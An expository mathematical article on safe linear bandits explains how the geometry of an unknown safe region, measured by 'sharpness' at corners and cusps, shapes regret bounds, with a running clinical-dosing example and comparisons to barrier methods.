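# How the shape of an unknown safe region affects regret in safe bandit optimization

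## Choosing actions when the edge of the safe region is unknown

In a bandit problem, the standard model of learning by trial and error, a learner picks one action per round, sees a noisy result for that action only, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of rounds. Safe bandit optimization adds a limit that every action must respect, and the learner does not know beforehand which actions respect it. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) gives toxicity limits in clinical trials as an example. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) is motivated by power grids, where an operator steers demand through prices and must never push the network past its operating limits.

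A learner that doesn't know where the safe region ends earns less reward, because it has to keep some distance from the edge. How much reward it loses over a long run depends partly on the region's shape.

Take a clinic that treats one patient after another with a mixture of two drugs. Each patient is a round, numbered $t = 1, \dots, T$. The action $x_t$ is the pair of doses, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The clinic then reads off two numbers, a benefit and a toxicity level:

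$$y_t = \theta\cdot x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad z_t = a\cdot x_t + \eta_t .$$

The first is the noisy reward and the second is the noisy constraint value. The vectors $\theta$ and $a$, which the clinic does not know, hold the average benefit and average toxicity per unit of each drug. The noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ represent variation between patients. The feasible region is the set of dose pairs whose average toxicity $a\cdot x$ is at most a limit $b$. Because the limit applies to the average, one patient's bad reaction by chance does not count as a breach.

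Regret is the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always playing the best safe action $x_*$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta\cdot(x_* - x_t).$$

Regret is measured against the best *safe* dose, so the clinic incurs no regret for avoiding a stronger dose that breaks the limit. But if it is too cautious and gives every patient the same tiny dose, it stays safe while its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

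Per-round safety means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$ chosen in advance, $a\cdot x_t \le b$ holds in every round, including the early ones, when the learner knows least. In bandit models that instead constrain a running total, such as a budget that the actions use up, a learner can make up for high use in one round with low use later, but under per-round safety it can't make up for a violation.

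### Two models of the limit

The setup above, with one linear limit, is the scalar model. The learner knows $b$ but not $a$. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that $b$ is positive, that the learner knows an upper bound $S_a$ on the length of $a$ (and a similar bound for $\theta$), and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They also assume a star-shaped action set, one that contains the whole segment from the zero dose to each of its points. Linearity is restrictive, since few drugs have a toxicity that rises in strict proportion to the dose. Amani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which they present as a first step. Their model also differs from the scalar model in that a single unknown vector governs both the loss and the constraint, through a known matrix, and the learner never observes the constraint value.

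Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, study a vector model. An action $x$ of dimension $d$ produces a response $\Theta x$ with $n$ components, where $\Theta$ is an unknown $n \times d$ matrix. The learner sees each component with noise. The response must lie in a known set $E$, which can have any shape as long as it is closed, bounded and has an interior. For the clinic, the response might be a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, and $E$ the set of pairs that the doctors accept. The reward is a known function $f$ of the response, and a change of size $s$ in the response changes the reward by at most $Ms$, for some constant $M$.

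In this model the learner knows the outline of $E$ exactly, but it doesn't know which doses $x$ map into $E$ because the linear map $\Theta$ is unknown. The feasible region in dose space is $\{x : \Theta x \in E\}$, restricted to the available doses.

The scalar model can be written as a vector model in which the two rows of $\Theta$ are $\theta$ and $a$, so that the response is the pair (benefit, toxicity). The function $f$ returns the first entry, and $E$ contains every pair whose second entry is at most $b$, truncated at values that no available dose can reach. The vectors $\theta$ and $a$ must not be parallel, because the vector model requires $\Theta$ to have full rank. The set of available actions matters in both models, because a single linear limit has no corners itself but forms one wherever it crosses the edge of the action set.

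The paper on directional optimism uses a model between these two. The reward is linear with its own unknown vector, as in the scalar model, but the constraint requires $Ax$, for an unknown matrix $A$, to lie in a known convex set with the origin in its interior.

### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

The limit applies from the first patient, when the clinic has no data. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) therefore calls knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" and assumes that one action is known to have a cost strictly below the limit. This could be the treatment the clinic already uses.

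A known bound $S_a$ on the length of the unknown vector $a$ also gives the clinic a set of doses it knows are safe. Since $a\cdot x$ is at most $S_a$ times the length of $x$, every dose pair of length $b/S_a$ or less is safe for any $a$ within the bound. Amani and colleagues begin by drawing random actions from a set of this kind. In the vector model, the corresponding starting set holds the actions whose response lies in $E$ for every matrix that the known bounds allow, and Hutchinson and colleagues assume that this set has a nonempty interior. The starting set needs to contain more than the zero action because if the clinic could give only the zero dose, its toxicity readings would be pure noise and it would learn nothing about $a$.

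A safe action with room around it helps the learner explore only if actions are related. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that per-round safety is impossible with unrelated treatments, because results for the safe one carry no information about the rest, and trying another might break the limit. Under the linear model, the same slope applies to low and high doses, so readings at low doses also help predict the effects of high ones. Because the action set is star-shaped, it includes the intermediate doses the clinic needs to work its way up.

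### From readings to a set of safe doses

How far up may it go? The usual answer starts from least squares. After $t-1$ rounds the learner computes

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^{\top}, \qquad \hat a_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} x_s z_s .$$

The vector $\hat a_t$ is the best fit to the toxicity readings, with a small penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the formula defined before there is enough data. The matrix $V_t$ measures how much the learner has tested each direction. If nearly all patients so far received the first drug, $V_t$ is large along that drug and small along the other.

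The second step puts a margin of error around the estimate. Textbook margins do not apply, because the clinic picks each dose in the light of earlier readings and the data points are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, got past this difficulty with a bound that holds in all rounds at once. Safe-bandit papers usually cite the same authors' conference paper of that year, *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). In the form that the scalar model uses, the confidence set is

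$$C_t = \{v : \|v-\hat a_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t\}, \qquad \beta_t = \rho\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+(t-1)/\lambda}{\delta/2}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Here $\|v\|_{V}$ is $\sqrt{v^{\top}Vv}$, $\rho$ is the noise scale, and $S$ is the larger of the known bounds on $a$ and $\theta$. The set is an ellipsoid, thin in the directions the learner has tested often and long in the others. The same construction around the benefit estimate $\hat\theta_t$ gives a confidence set for $\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both sets contain the true vectors in every round, which is the kind of guarantee per-round safety requires.

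Third, the learner turns uncertainty about $a$ into uncertainty about a particular dose. As $v$ ranges over $C_t$, the predicted toxicity of $x$ ranges over $\hat a_t\cdot x \pm \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The confidence width of $x$ is the length of that interval:

$$w_t(x) = 2\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

Two sets of doses follow. The pessimistic set contains the doses that are safe under every parameter in the confidence set, and the optimistic set those that are safe under at least one:

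$$P_t = \{x : \hat a_t\cdot x + \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le b\}, \qquad O_t = \{x : \hat a_t\cdot x - \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le b\},$$

with $x$ restricted in both cases to the available actions. As long as the confidence set contains the truth, the feasible region lies between them. A learner that plays only from $P_t$ keeps per-round safety.

Suppose a clinic is testing a single drug with a toxicity limit of $b=0.5$ and a true toxicity slope of 1. The known bounds are $S_a=S=2$, so the clinic knows from the start that doses up to 0.25 are safe. It gives 1,584 patients a dose of 0.25. Each adds $0.25^2$ to $V_t$, which rises from $\lambda=1$ to 100. With noise of scale 0.6 and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta_t$ is about 4, so the clinic knows the slope to within $4/\sqrt{100}=0.4$. If its estimate is exactly 1, the slope could be anything from 0.6 to 1.4. The pessimistic set then ends at a dose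 of $0.5/1.4\approx 0.36$ and the optimistic set at $0.5/0.6\approx 0.83$, while the true edge is at 0.5. Once the margin on the slope has fallen to 0.04, the two sets end at about 0.48 and 0.52.

In the vector model, each row of $\Theta$ gets its own ellipsoid in the same way, with $\delta$ divided among the $n$ rows. For a given dose, the possible responses then fill a box around the predicted response. The dose belongs to the pessimistic set if the whole box fits inside $E$, and to the optimistic set if the box intersects $E$.

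### How quickly the uncertainty runs out

A learner that keeps playing actions with large confidence widths does not stay uncertain for long, since each such action adds data in the very direction where data was short. Over a whole run the widths of the played actions satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(x_t) \;\le\; 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)} ,$$

for actions of length at most 1 and $\lambda\ge 1$. Because $\beta_T$ itself grows like $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms, the total is about $d\sqrt T$.

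The proof, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace back to work by Lai and others around 1980, uses the determinant of $V_t$, a measure of the total information gathered. Playing $x_t$ multiplies the determinant by exactly $1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$. When actions are bounded, the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most $d\log(1+T/(\lambda d))$ over the whole run. The squares of the played $\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ therefore add up to at most twice that amount, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the sum of the norms themselves, with an extra factor of $\sqrt T$. Researchers call this result the elliptical potential lemma, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) lists it as a standard tool for linear bandits. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) gives sequences of actions showing that, in one dimension,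 the argument's bound of $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ cannot be improved. This limits what the proof method can show but does not rule out better algorithms.

The $\sqrt T$ rate that recurs in this field comes from the lemma. The other common rate in safe bandits is $T^{2/3}$, which Amani and colleagues proved for their algorithm when the best action lies on the boundary. At $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per patient is 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and a clinic with $T^{2/3}$ regret would need a billion patients to bring its average down to 0.001. With linear regret, the average loss per patient never falls, however many patients the clinic treats.

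### The cost of learning and the cost of caution

Suppose that in each round the learner looks through the pessimistic set and through the confidence set for $\theta$, and picks the dose $x_t$ and the benefit vector $\tilde\theta_t$ that together promise the highest reward. This is the principle of optimism, which pushes a learner to try whatever might still turn out to be good. The regret of the round then splits in two:

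$$\theta\cdot x_* - \theta\cdot x_t \;=\; \underbrace{\tilde\theta_t\cdot x_t - \theta\cdot x_t}_{\text{cost of learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\theta\cdot x_* - \tilde\theta_t\cdot x_t}_{\text{cost of caution}} .$$

The first part is the gap between the learner's optimistic estimate of the reward from $x_t$ and the mean reward of $x_t$. Both $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta_t$ lie in the confidence set, so the gap is at most the width $w_t(x_t)$, and by the lemma the total over the run is about $d\sqrt T$. Every linear bandit algorithm of this type incurs this regret, with or without a safety limit.

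Without a limit, the second part is never positive. The learner could have chosen $x_*$ together with the true $\theta$, so the pair it did choose has at least as high a predicted reward. With a limit, this reasoning fails because $x_*$ may lie outside the pessimistic set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". The lemma does not directly help bound this loss, because it covers only actions the learner plays, and the loss comes from uncertainty about an action the learner may not yet be allowed to play.

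How regret is divided between the two parts depends partly on the algorithm and its analysis. Pacchiano and colleagues enlarge the confidence set for the reward until the optimistic estimate of the reward of $x_t$ exceeds the true reward of $x_*$, even when the learner cannot yet choose $x_*$. This makes the second part zero or negative but the first part larger. In the paper on directional optimism, the learner picks a target from the optimistic set and scales it down until it is certainly safe, so the loss from caution is the reward given up by scaling. The growth rate of regret therefore depends on the algorithm and its analysis as well as the region, and a poor rate for one algorithm does not prove that the region is hard.

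Still, shape affects regret through the reward lost to caution. With one drug, the best dose is 0.5, the highest dose the clinic can certify is 0.36, and the difference shrinks along with the margin of error. With several limits at once, the best dose may produce a response in a corner of $E$, and the clinic has to find a dose whose whole box of possible responses fits inside $E$. The box can sit close to the tip of a wide corner but has to sit much further back in a narrow one, so the same uncertainty loses more reward there. For the vector model, Hutchinson and colleagues bound this loss by $M$ times the sharpness of the set of feasible responses. Sharpness measures how far a region can recede when a margin of a given size has to fit inside it.

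## How far a safe region recedes when it is shrunk

Hutchinson and colleagues treat the margin as a ball of radius $\Delta$ and give three definitions, which involve only a set and a number, with no actions, rewards or data. Let $D$ be a closed and bounded set in $m$ dimensions, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the norm that fixes the shape of the ball. The shrunk set keeps the points of $D$ around which the ball still fits:

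$$D_\Delta=\{x\in D:\ x+v\in D\ \text{ for every } v \text{ with } \|v\|\le\Delta\}.$$

The maximum shrinkage $H$ is the largest $\Delta$ for which the shrunk set still contains a point. Sharpness is the largest distance from a point of $D$ to the nearest point of the shrunk set:

$$\mathrm{Sharp}_D(\Delta)=\max_{x\in D}\ \min_{y\in D_\Delta}\|x-y\|_2 .$$

We call the inner minimum the recession at $x$. It is the distance from $x$ to the closest point a cautious learner could aim for instead. Sharpness is the largest recession over the whole region.

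The Euclidean norm gives a round ball. In the vector model, the possible responses fill a box, so the regret analysis uses the maximum norm, whose ball is a cube of half-width $\Delta$. In both cases, sharpness uses the Euclidean distance between $x$ and $y$.

No ball of positive radius fits inside a line segment in the plane. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that such a ball fits inside a set if and only if the set has a nonempty interior, and that in this case the shrunk set is nonempty for every $\Delta$ from 0 to $H$, inclusive. For a disk of radius 1, $H$ is 1, and shrinking the disk by that amount leaves only its centre.

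Most of this is already known in convex geometry, where the shrunk set is called an inner parallel body. *Fuzzy vectors via convex bodies* (2019) gives the same formula for it and notes that the inner parallel body of a convex set is convex as long as it is nonempty. Sharpness is the Hausdorff distance between $D$ and $D_\Delta$, which is the larger of how far a point of $D$ can be from $D_\Delta$ and how far a point of $D_\Delta$ can be from $D$. The second distance is always zero here because $D_\Delta$ lies inside $D$.

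### Disks, wedges and cusps

The calculations that follow are plain trigonometry and do not come from the paper. They use a round ball.

When a region is shrunk by $\Delta$, every point on its edge recedes by at least $\Delta$. If a point $y$ of the shrunk set were closer than $\Delta$ to an edge point, the ball of radius $\Delta$ around $y$, which lies in the region, would contain a neighbourhood of that edge point, so the point would not be on the edge. Shrinking a disk by $\Delta$ gives a smaller disk with the same centre, so every edge point recedes by exactly $\Delta$.

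At a corner the ball has to stay clear of two sides at once. Let the sides meet at an angle $\varphi$, and put the centre of the ball on the line that halves the angle, at distance $s$ from the tip. Each side is then $s\sin(\varphi/2)$ away, so the ball fits once $s$ reaches

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{\sin(\varphi/2)} .$$

A right-angled corner recedes by about $1.41\Delta$, and a 20-degree corner by about $5.8\Delta$. As the angle $\varphi$ approaches 180 degrees, the corner flattens and the distance it recedes falls to $\Delta$.

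A cusp narrows faster than any wedge. An example is the region $|y|\le x^p$ with $p>1$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its half-width at distance $x$ from the tip is $x^p$, so a ball of radius $\Delta$ first fits at roughly $x=\Delta^{1/p}$. For $p=2$ and $\Delta=0.01$, this distance is 0.1.

| Shape at the point | Recession | $\Delta=0.01$ | $\Delta=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a disk | $\Delta$ | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
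| Right-angled corner | $1.41\Delta$ | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| Corner of 20 degrees | $5.8\Delta$ | 0.058 | 0.00058 |
| Cusp, $p=2$ | about $\Delta^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Cusp, $p=3$ | about $\Delta^{1/3}$ | 0.22 | 0.046 |

When the learner cuts its error by a factor of 100, the corners recede a hundredth as far as before, while the cusp with $p=2$ recedes a tenth as far. That cusp recedes as far as a wedge of about 11 degrees at $\Delta=0.01$, and as far as a wedge of about 1 degree at $\Delta=0.0001$. A thin hair attached to a disk is worse than any cusp. No ball fits inside the hair, so its end recedes by at least the hair's full length however small $\Delta$ becomes.

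When a cube replaces the round ball, the region's orientation also matters. A square region with sides parallel to the axes still recedes by $1.41\Delta$ at its corners, but the same square rotated by 45 degrees recedes by $2\Delta$ there.

### Flat faces and the angles between them

Many safety limits are linear, and a region with finitely many flat faces is a polytope. Write it as the set of points that satisfy $a_j\cdot x\le b_j$ for each face $j$. A point belongs to the shrunk set if the inequality still holds after the worst possible error, which gives

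$$a_j\cdot x\le b_j-\Delta\|a_j\|_\star .$$

The norm $\|a_j\|_\star$ is the Euclidean length of $a_j$ for a round ball and the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a_j$ for a cube. Each face therefore moves inwards parallel to itself.

To bound the sharpness, Hutchinson and colleagues use the fact that the distance to a convex set is a convex function of the starting point, so on a polytope it is largest at a corner. A corner $u$ is the place where $m$ faces meet, the solution of $Au=b$, where the rows of $A$ are the vectors $a_j$ of those faces. After the slide the same faces meet at a point $v$ with $Av=b-\Delta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lists the values $\|a_j\|_\star$. Subtracting the two equations gives $u-v=\Delta A^{-1}\alpha$, and the distance is at most $\Delta$ times a constant. In full, the bound is

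$$\mathrm{Sharp}_D(\Delta)\le\sqrt m\,C\,K\,\Delta .$$

The factor $C$ is 1 for a round ball and $\sqrt m$ for a cube. The factor $K$ is the largest condition number among all sets of $m$ linearly independent constraints. The condition number of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector divided by the least it can stretch one.

A high condition number means that the faces are close to parallel. When two lines cross at a shallow angle, a slight shift in either line moves the crossing point a long way. If two sides meet at an angle $\varphi$ of at most 90 degrees and their normal vectors have equal length, the condition number is $\cot(\varphi/2)$. At a right angle, the condition number is 1 and the bound of $1.41\Delta$ is exact. At 20 degrees, the condition number is 5.7 and the bound is $8.0\Delta$, while the true recession is $5.8\Delta$.

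For blunt corners the bound can be much too large, because two sides that meet at 170 degrees are as close to parallel as two that meet at 10 degrees. The corners of a regular 36-sided polygon recede by only $1.004\Delta$, but $K$ is 11.4 and the bound is about $16\Delta$. $K$ also depends on how one writes the constraints. Multiplying one inequality by 10 changes the condition number but not the region, so values of $K$ are comparable only when all the $a_j$ have the same length.

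Hutchinson and colleagues simulated three stretched diamonds in three dimensions, defined by $b_1|y_1|+b_2|y_2|+b_3|y_3|\le 1$. All three have $b_2=b_3=0.1$, while $b_1$ is $0.1$, $0.1/2$ and $0.1/3$, which puts the tip on the first axis at 10, 20 and 30. Shrinking a diamond by a cube of half-width $\Delta$ lowers the right-hand side from 1 to $1-\Delta(b_1+b_2+b_3)$. Dividing this reduction by $b_1$ shows that the tips recede by $3\Delta$, $5\Delta$ and $7\Delta$. The stretching was meant to change the sharpness without changing the maximum shrinkage $H$. It does this under the 1-norm, where $H$ is 10 for all three sets. For the cube, which the regret analysis uses, $H$ rises from 3.3 to 4.0 to 4.3, so the longer diamonds have sharper tips and can also be shrunk slightly further before they become empty.

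### Why convex regions recede in proportion

Hutchinson and colleagues extend the linear bound from polytopes to other regions by fitting polytopes inside them. Every ball that fits in a set also fits in any larger set containing it, so a point in the smaller set recedes no further in the larger one. To bound the recession at $x$, it is therefore enough to find a polytope that has an interior, contains $x$ and stays within the region. They call a region polytope-sharp if every one of its points has such a polytope. No such polytope can contain the tip of a cusp, so a region with a cusp is not polytope-sharp.

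Every closed, bounded, convex region with a nonempty interior meets this condition. Such a region contains a small cube. For any point $x$ in the region, the segments from $x$ to the points of that cube form a polytope that contains $x$ and, by convexity, lies inside the region.

For a general polytope-sharp region, the paper bounds sharpness by $\Delta$ times a constant that depends on the largest condition number of the chosen polytopes and on the smallest of their maximum shrinkages. Covering the region can take infinitely many polytopes, and their maximum shrinkages can then approach zero, but the proof assumes a positive minimum because each polytope has an interior. One counterexample is a square with infinitely many triangular spikes crowding towards one end of its top side, where spike $k$ has height $1/k$ and base $1/k^3$. Every point lies in the square or in a spike, so the region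 meets the definition. A ball of radius $\Delta$ cannot enter a spike whose base is narrower than $2\Delta$, and the tallest such spike has a height of about $(2\Delta)^{1/3}$, so the region's sharpness shrinks no faster than $\Delta^{1/3}$. The linear bound needs polytopes whose angles and sizes stay within common limits over the whole region.

Convex regions are safe from this problem, and a shorter argument shows it. Let $c$ be the centre of a largest ball that fits inside the region, so that its radius is $H$. From any point $x$, move the fraction $\Delta/H$ of the way towards $c$:

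$$y=\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{H}\Big)x+\frac{\Delta}{H}\,c .$$

Each point within $\Delta$ of $y$ lies on a segment between $x$ and some point of the large ball, so by convexity it belongs to the region. Hence $y$ is in the shrunk set. If $R$ is the distance from $c$ to the farthest point of the region, then

$$\mathrm{Sharp}_D(\Delta)\le\frac{R}{H}\,\Delta .$$

This bound is exact for the disk, the square and all three stretched diamonds. It is a special case of the known property that inner parallel bodies form a concave family as the shrinkage grows. *Stability of reverse isoperimetric inequalities in the plane* (2024) takes this property from a textbook lemma.

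The sharpness of a convex region is therefore at least $\Delta$, the minimum at the edge, and at most $(R/H)\Delta$. The shape changes the constant in front of $\Delta$ but not the exponent. A needle-thin triangle and a disk both have sharpness of order $\Delta$, so a theorem whose exponent depends on the shape only through sharpness gives the same exponent for both.

The constant can still matter more than the exponent at any precision a learner reaches. The tip of a triangle with an angle of 1 degree recedes by about $115\Delta$. At $\Delta=0.001$, this is 0.115, compared with only 0.03 for the cusp with $p=2$. The cusp recedes farther than the tip only when $\Delta$ is below about 0.00008.

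Constants can also grow with the number of dimensions. In *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits*, Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) study a coordinator who chooses actions for $M$ agents under one joint safety limit, while each agent adds noise to its readings for privacy. They calculate the sharpness of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner at a base point and, for each agent $m$, another at distance $c_m$ along that agent's axis. If all the $c_m$ are equal and the margin is a cube, the outer corners recede by $\sqrt{M(4M-3)}\,\Delta$, which is about $3.2\Delta$ for two agents and $19\Delta$ for ten.

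In the setting Zibaie and colleagues study, agents add different amounts of noise, so the box of possible responses is longer in some directions than in others. They divide each coordinate by the scale of its uncertainty, which turns the box into a cube, and then measure the sharpness of the rescaled region. Rescaling changes the angles at the corners, so the sharpness of a given safety limit depends on the pattern of uncertainty. For a fixed regret budget, they find a set of privacy levels at which no agent can gain privacy without another losing some. At those levels, the total noise in an agent's shared reading is proportional to $c_m$, so an agent with twice the room can send readings that are twice as noisy.

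### Nonconvex regions without cusps

Convexity is sufficient for a linear bound but not necessary. An L-shaped region is nonconvex because one corner points inwards, but it is the union of two rectangles, which are convex, so a linear bound still holds. The inward corner recedes by only $\Delta$. A five-pointed star and a ring also have linear bounds.

The argument with the point $c$ uses only the segments between $x$ and the points of the central ball, so it also covers nonconvex regions that are star-shaped about every point of some ball. These regions recede in proportion to $\Delta$. It is not enough for a region to be star-shaped about a single centre, as the action sets in the scalar model are. For example, the cusp $|y|\le x^2$, cut off at $x=1$, contains the whole segment from $(1,0)$ to each of its points, but its tip recedes like $\sqrt\Delta$.

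A nonconvex region can also lose a whole part at once. Suppose a large square has a corridor of width 0.1 and length 1 attached to it. At $\Delta=0.04$, the far end of the corridor recedes by about 0.06. At $\Delta=0.06$, a ball of radius $\Delta$ no longer fits into the corridor, and the far end recedes by more than 1. A linear bound still holds, but only with a constant large enough to cover this jump. The general bound by Hutchinson and colleagues covers this case by including the ratio of the region's diameter to the smallest maximum shrinkage among the chosen polytopes. In a convex region, such a jump cannot happen while $\Delta$ is below the maximum shrinkage.

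### A similar condition in barrier methods

A different kind of algorithm has a related requirement. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a policy, such as a language model, from human judgments and require every policy they try during training to satisfy limits on harmful output. They add a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the slack in any constraint shrinks to zero, which pushes the policy away from the edge of the safe region. This works only if some direction leads away from all nearby edges at once. Chen and colleagues take this condition, an extended form of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, from Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*.

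Let $g_i(x)$ be the slack in constraint $i$, positive inside the region and zero on its edge. The condition asks for two positive constants, $\nu$ and $\ell$. At every feasible point there must be a unit direction $s$ with

$$s\cdot\nabla g_i(x)\ge\ell\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ with } 0<g_i(x)\le\nu .$$

Moving along $s$ then increases the slack in every nearly active constraint at a rate of at least $\ell$.

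The condition excludes the cusps in the table, although Chen and colleagues do not discuss cusps. The region $|y|\le x^2$ has the constraints $x^2-y\ge0$ and $x^2+y\ge0$. At the point $(x,0)$ their gradients are $(2x,-1)$ and $(2x,1)$, so no unit direction raises both slacks at a rate above $2x$. This rate falls to zero at the tip, so no positive $\ell$ works. For a wedge, let the slacks be the distances to the two sides. Near the tip, the best direction bisects the angle and raises both slacks at the rate $\sin(\varphi/2)$. With $\ell=\sin(\varphi/2)$, the recession found earlier is exactly $\Delta/\ell$.

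Narrow passages cause trouble for both ideas. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates a point midway between two nearly active constraints whose gradients point in opposite directions. Any step away from one edge leads towards the other, so the condition fails there for the given threshold. In a straight corridor, the condition holds if the threshold is less than half the width, and part of the corridor remains after shrinking if $\Delta$ is also less than half the width.

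The barrier condition and sharpness do not match exactly, because the condition depends on which functions describe the region and sharpness does not. For example, describing a disk by the cube of the distance to its edge makes the gradient zero at the edge, so the condition fails even though a disk is as blunt as a region can be.

The two conditions also buy different things. A linear bound on sharpness limits how far a cautious learner has to stay from the best response. The barrier condition limits how close an iterate can come to the edge, which matters because, in the analysis by Ni and Kamgarpour, the number of samples needed for an accurate step grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest slack. Without the condition, they show, the slack can become as small as $e^{-1/\eta}$, up to a constant, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. With it, Chen and colleagues guarantee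 a slack of at least $c\eta$, where

$$c=\frac32\Big(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L}\Big)^m ,$$

Here $m$ is now the number of constraints, and $L$ bounds how fast any slack can change. For two constraints that meet at 20 degrees, $\ell/L$ is about 0.17 and $c$ is about 0.00003. The guarantee is far weaker than the corner's geometry suggests, and it worsens exponentially with the number of constraints.

### The worst point and the best response

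Sharpness is the maximum recession over all points of the region, but the learner loses reward only through the recession at the best safe response. These two distances can scale with different powers of $\Delta$. Suppose the region is the earlier cusp $|y|\le x^2$, cut off at $x=1$, and the reward is $x$. Then the point $(1,0)$ is a best response, and it recedes by $\Delta$. The tip recedes by about $\sqrt\Delta$, but this doesn't affect the loss because the tip has the lowest reward in the region. If the reward is $-x$ instead, the tip is the best response. At $\Delta=0.0001$, this change of reward increases the recession at the best response from 0.0001 to about 0.01.

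Convex regions differ in the constant that multiplies $\Delta$. A triangle with angles of 20, 80 and 80 degrees recedes by $5.8\Delta$ at its narrow corner, by about $1.6\Delta$ at each of the other two corners and by $\Delta$ along most of its sides. A best response that lies deeper than $\Delta$ inside the region does not recede.

The proof by Hutchinson and colleagues first bounds the loss of reward by $M$ times the local quantity, the distance from the best response to the nearest point of the shrunk set. The last line replaces this distance with the sharpness of the whole region. The resulting guarantee holds for every reward function with the same $M$, but a cusp elsewhere in the region loosens the bound even when the region recedes little near the optimum.

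The learner could avoid the replacement when the available actions can produce every response in $E$, because the set of feasible responses is then $E$ itself. The learner knows $E$ and the reward function $f$, so before the first round it can compute the best response and how far that response recedes for any $\Delta$.

If the available actions restrict the responses, the relevant set is the part of $E$ that they can reach. Shrinking that whole set is more cautious than necessary, because the learner knows exactly which actions are available and needs no margin at the edge of the action set. At a corner of angle $\varphi$ between a safety limit and the edge of the action set, only the safety limit has to move inwards, so the tip recedes by $\Delta/\sin\varphi$. For a corner of 20 degrees, this is about $2.9\Delta$, about half the distance that sharpness gives for the same angle.

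## From the shape of the region to a regret exponent

Sharpness turns a margin $\Delta$ into a distance from the best response. Converting that distance to regret also requires knowing how large the margin is in each round and how much reward the learner gives up to make it smaller. Both depend on the algorithm. Hutchinson and colleagues work them out in the vector model for an explore-then-exploit scheme, which samples known-safe actions at random for $T'$ rounds and then optimizes. Safe-LUCB, the earlier algorithm by Amani and colleagues, has the same two phases.

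### Random actions first, optimism afterwards

The learner starts with the set of available actions, the set $E$, the reward function $f$ and the known bounds. Actions have length at most 1, and each row of $\Theta$ has length at most $S$. The learner uses this information to compute the starting set of known-safe actions.

In rounds 1 to $T'$ the learner ignores reward and draws actions at random from the starting set. The draws have to cover every direction. Hutchinson and colleagues give one way to do this. Take a ball of radius $r$ inside the starting set, with centre $v$. In each round, draw a vector $u_t$ of length 1 uniformly from all directions and play

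$$x_t = v+\frac r2\,u_t .$$

On average, such a round adds $vv^\top+\frac{r^2}{4d}I$ to the matrix $V_t$, so the expected gain in every direction is at least $\mu=r^2/(4d)$ per round. The actual gain in some direction could be smaller, but if $T'$ is at least $(8/\mu)\log(d/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every direction has gained at least $\mu T'/2$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$ is at least $\lambda+\mu T'/2$.

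After round $T'$, the learner follows the principle of optimism. In every round, it chooses an action $x$ from the pessimistic set and a matrix $\tilde\Theta$ from the confidence set that together maximize the predicted reward $f(\tilde\Theta x)$, then plays $x$. For a general $f$, this maximization can be a hard optimization problem, and the theorem assumes that the learner solves it exactly.

The random phase makes up for a limit of the elliptical potential lemma, which covers only the actions the learner plays. Once every direction has enough data, the predictions for *every* action are accurate, whether or not the learner has tried it. Any matrix in the confidence set then predicts each component of the response to within

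$$\Delta=\frac{2\beta_T}{\sqrt{\lambda+\mu T'/2}}$$

of its true value. Here $\beta_T$ is the radius of the confidence sets at the end of the run. Up to constants and logarithms, $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$.

### Exploration, caution and learning

Let $Y$ be the set of feasible responses, those that lie in $E$ and that some available action produces. For $\lambda\ge1$, the main theorem by Hutchinson and colleagues bounds the regret by three costs:

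$$R_T\;\le\;\underbrace{2M\sqrt n\,S\,T'}_{\text{exploration}}\;+\;\underbrace{M(T-T')\,\mathrm{Sharp}_Y(\Delta)}_{\text{caution}}\;+\;\underbrace{M\beta_T\sqrt{8nd\,(T-T')\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)}}_{\text{learning}} .$$

Their version has an extra factor of $\max(H,1)$ in the cost of learning, where $H$ is the maximum shrinkage of $Y$. That factor is unnecessary when actions have length at most 1 and the penalty satisfies $\lambda\ge1$.

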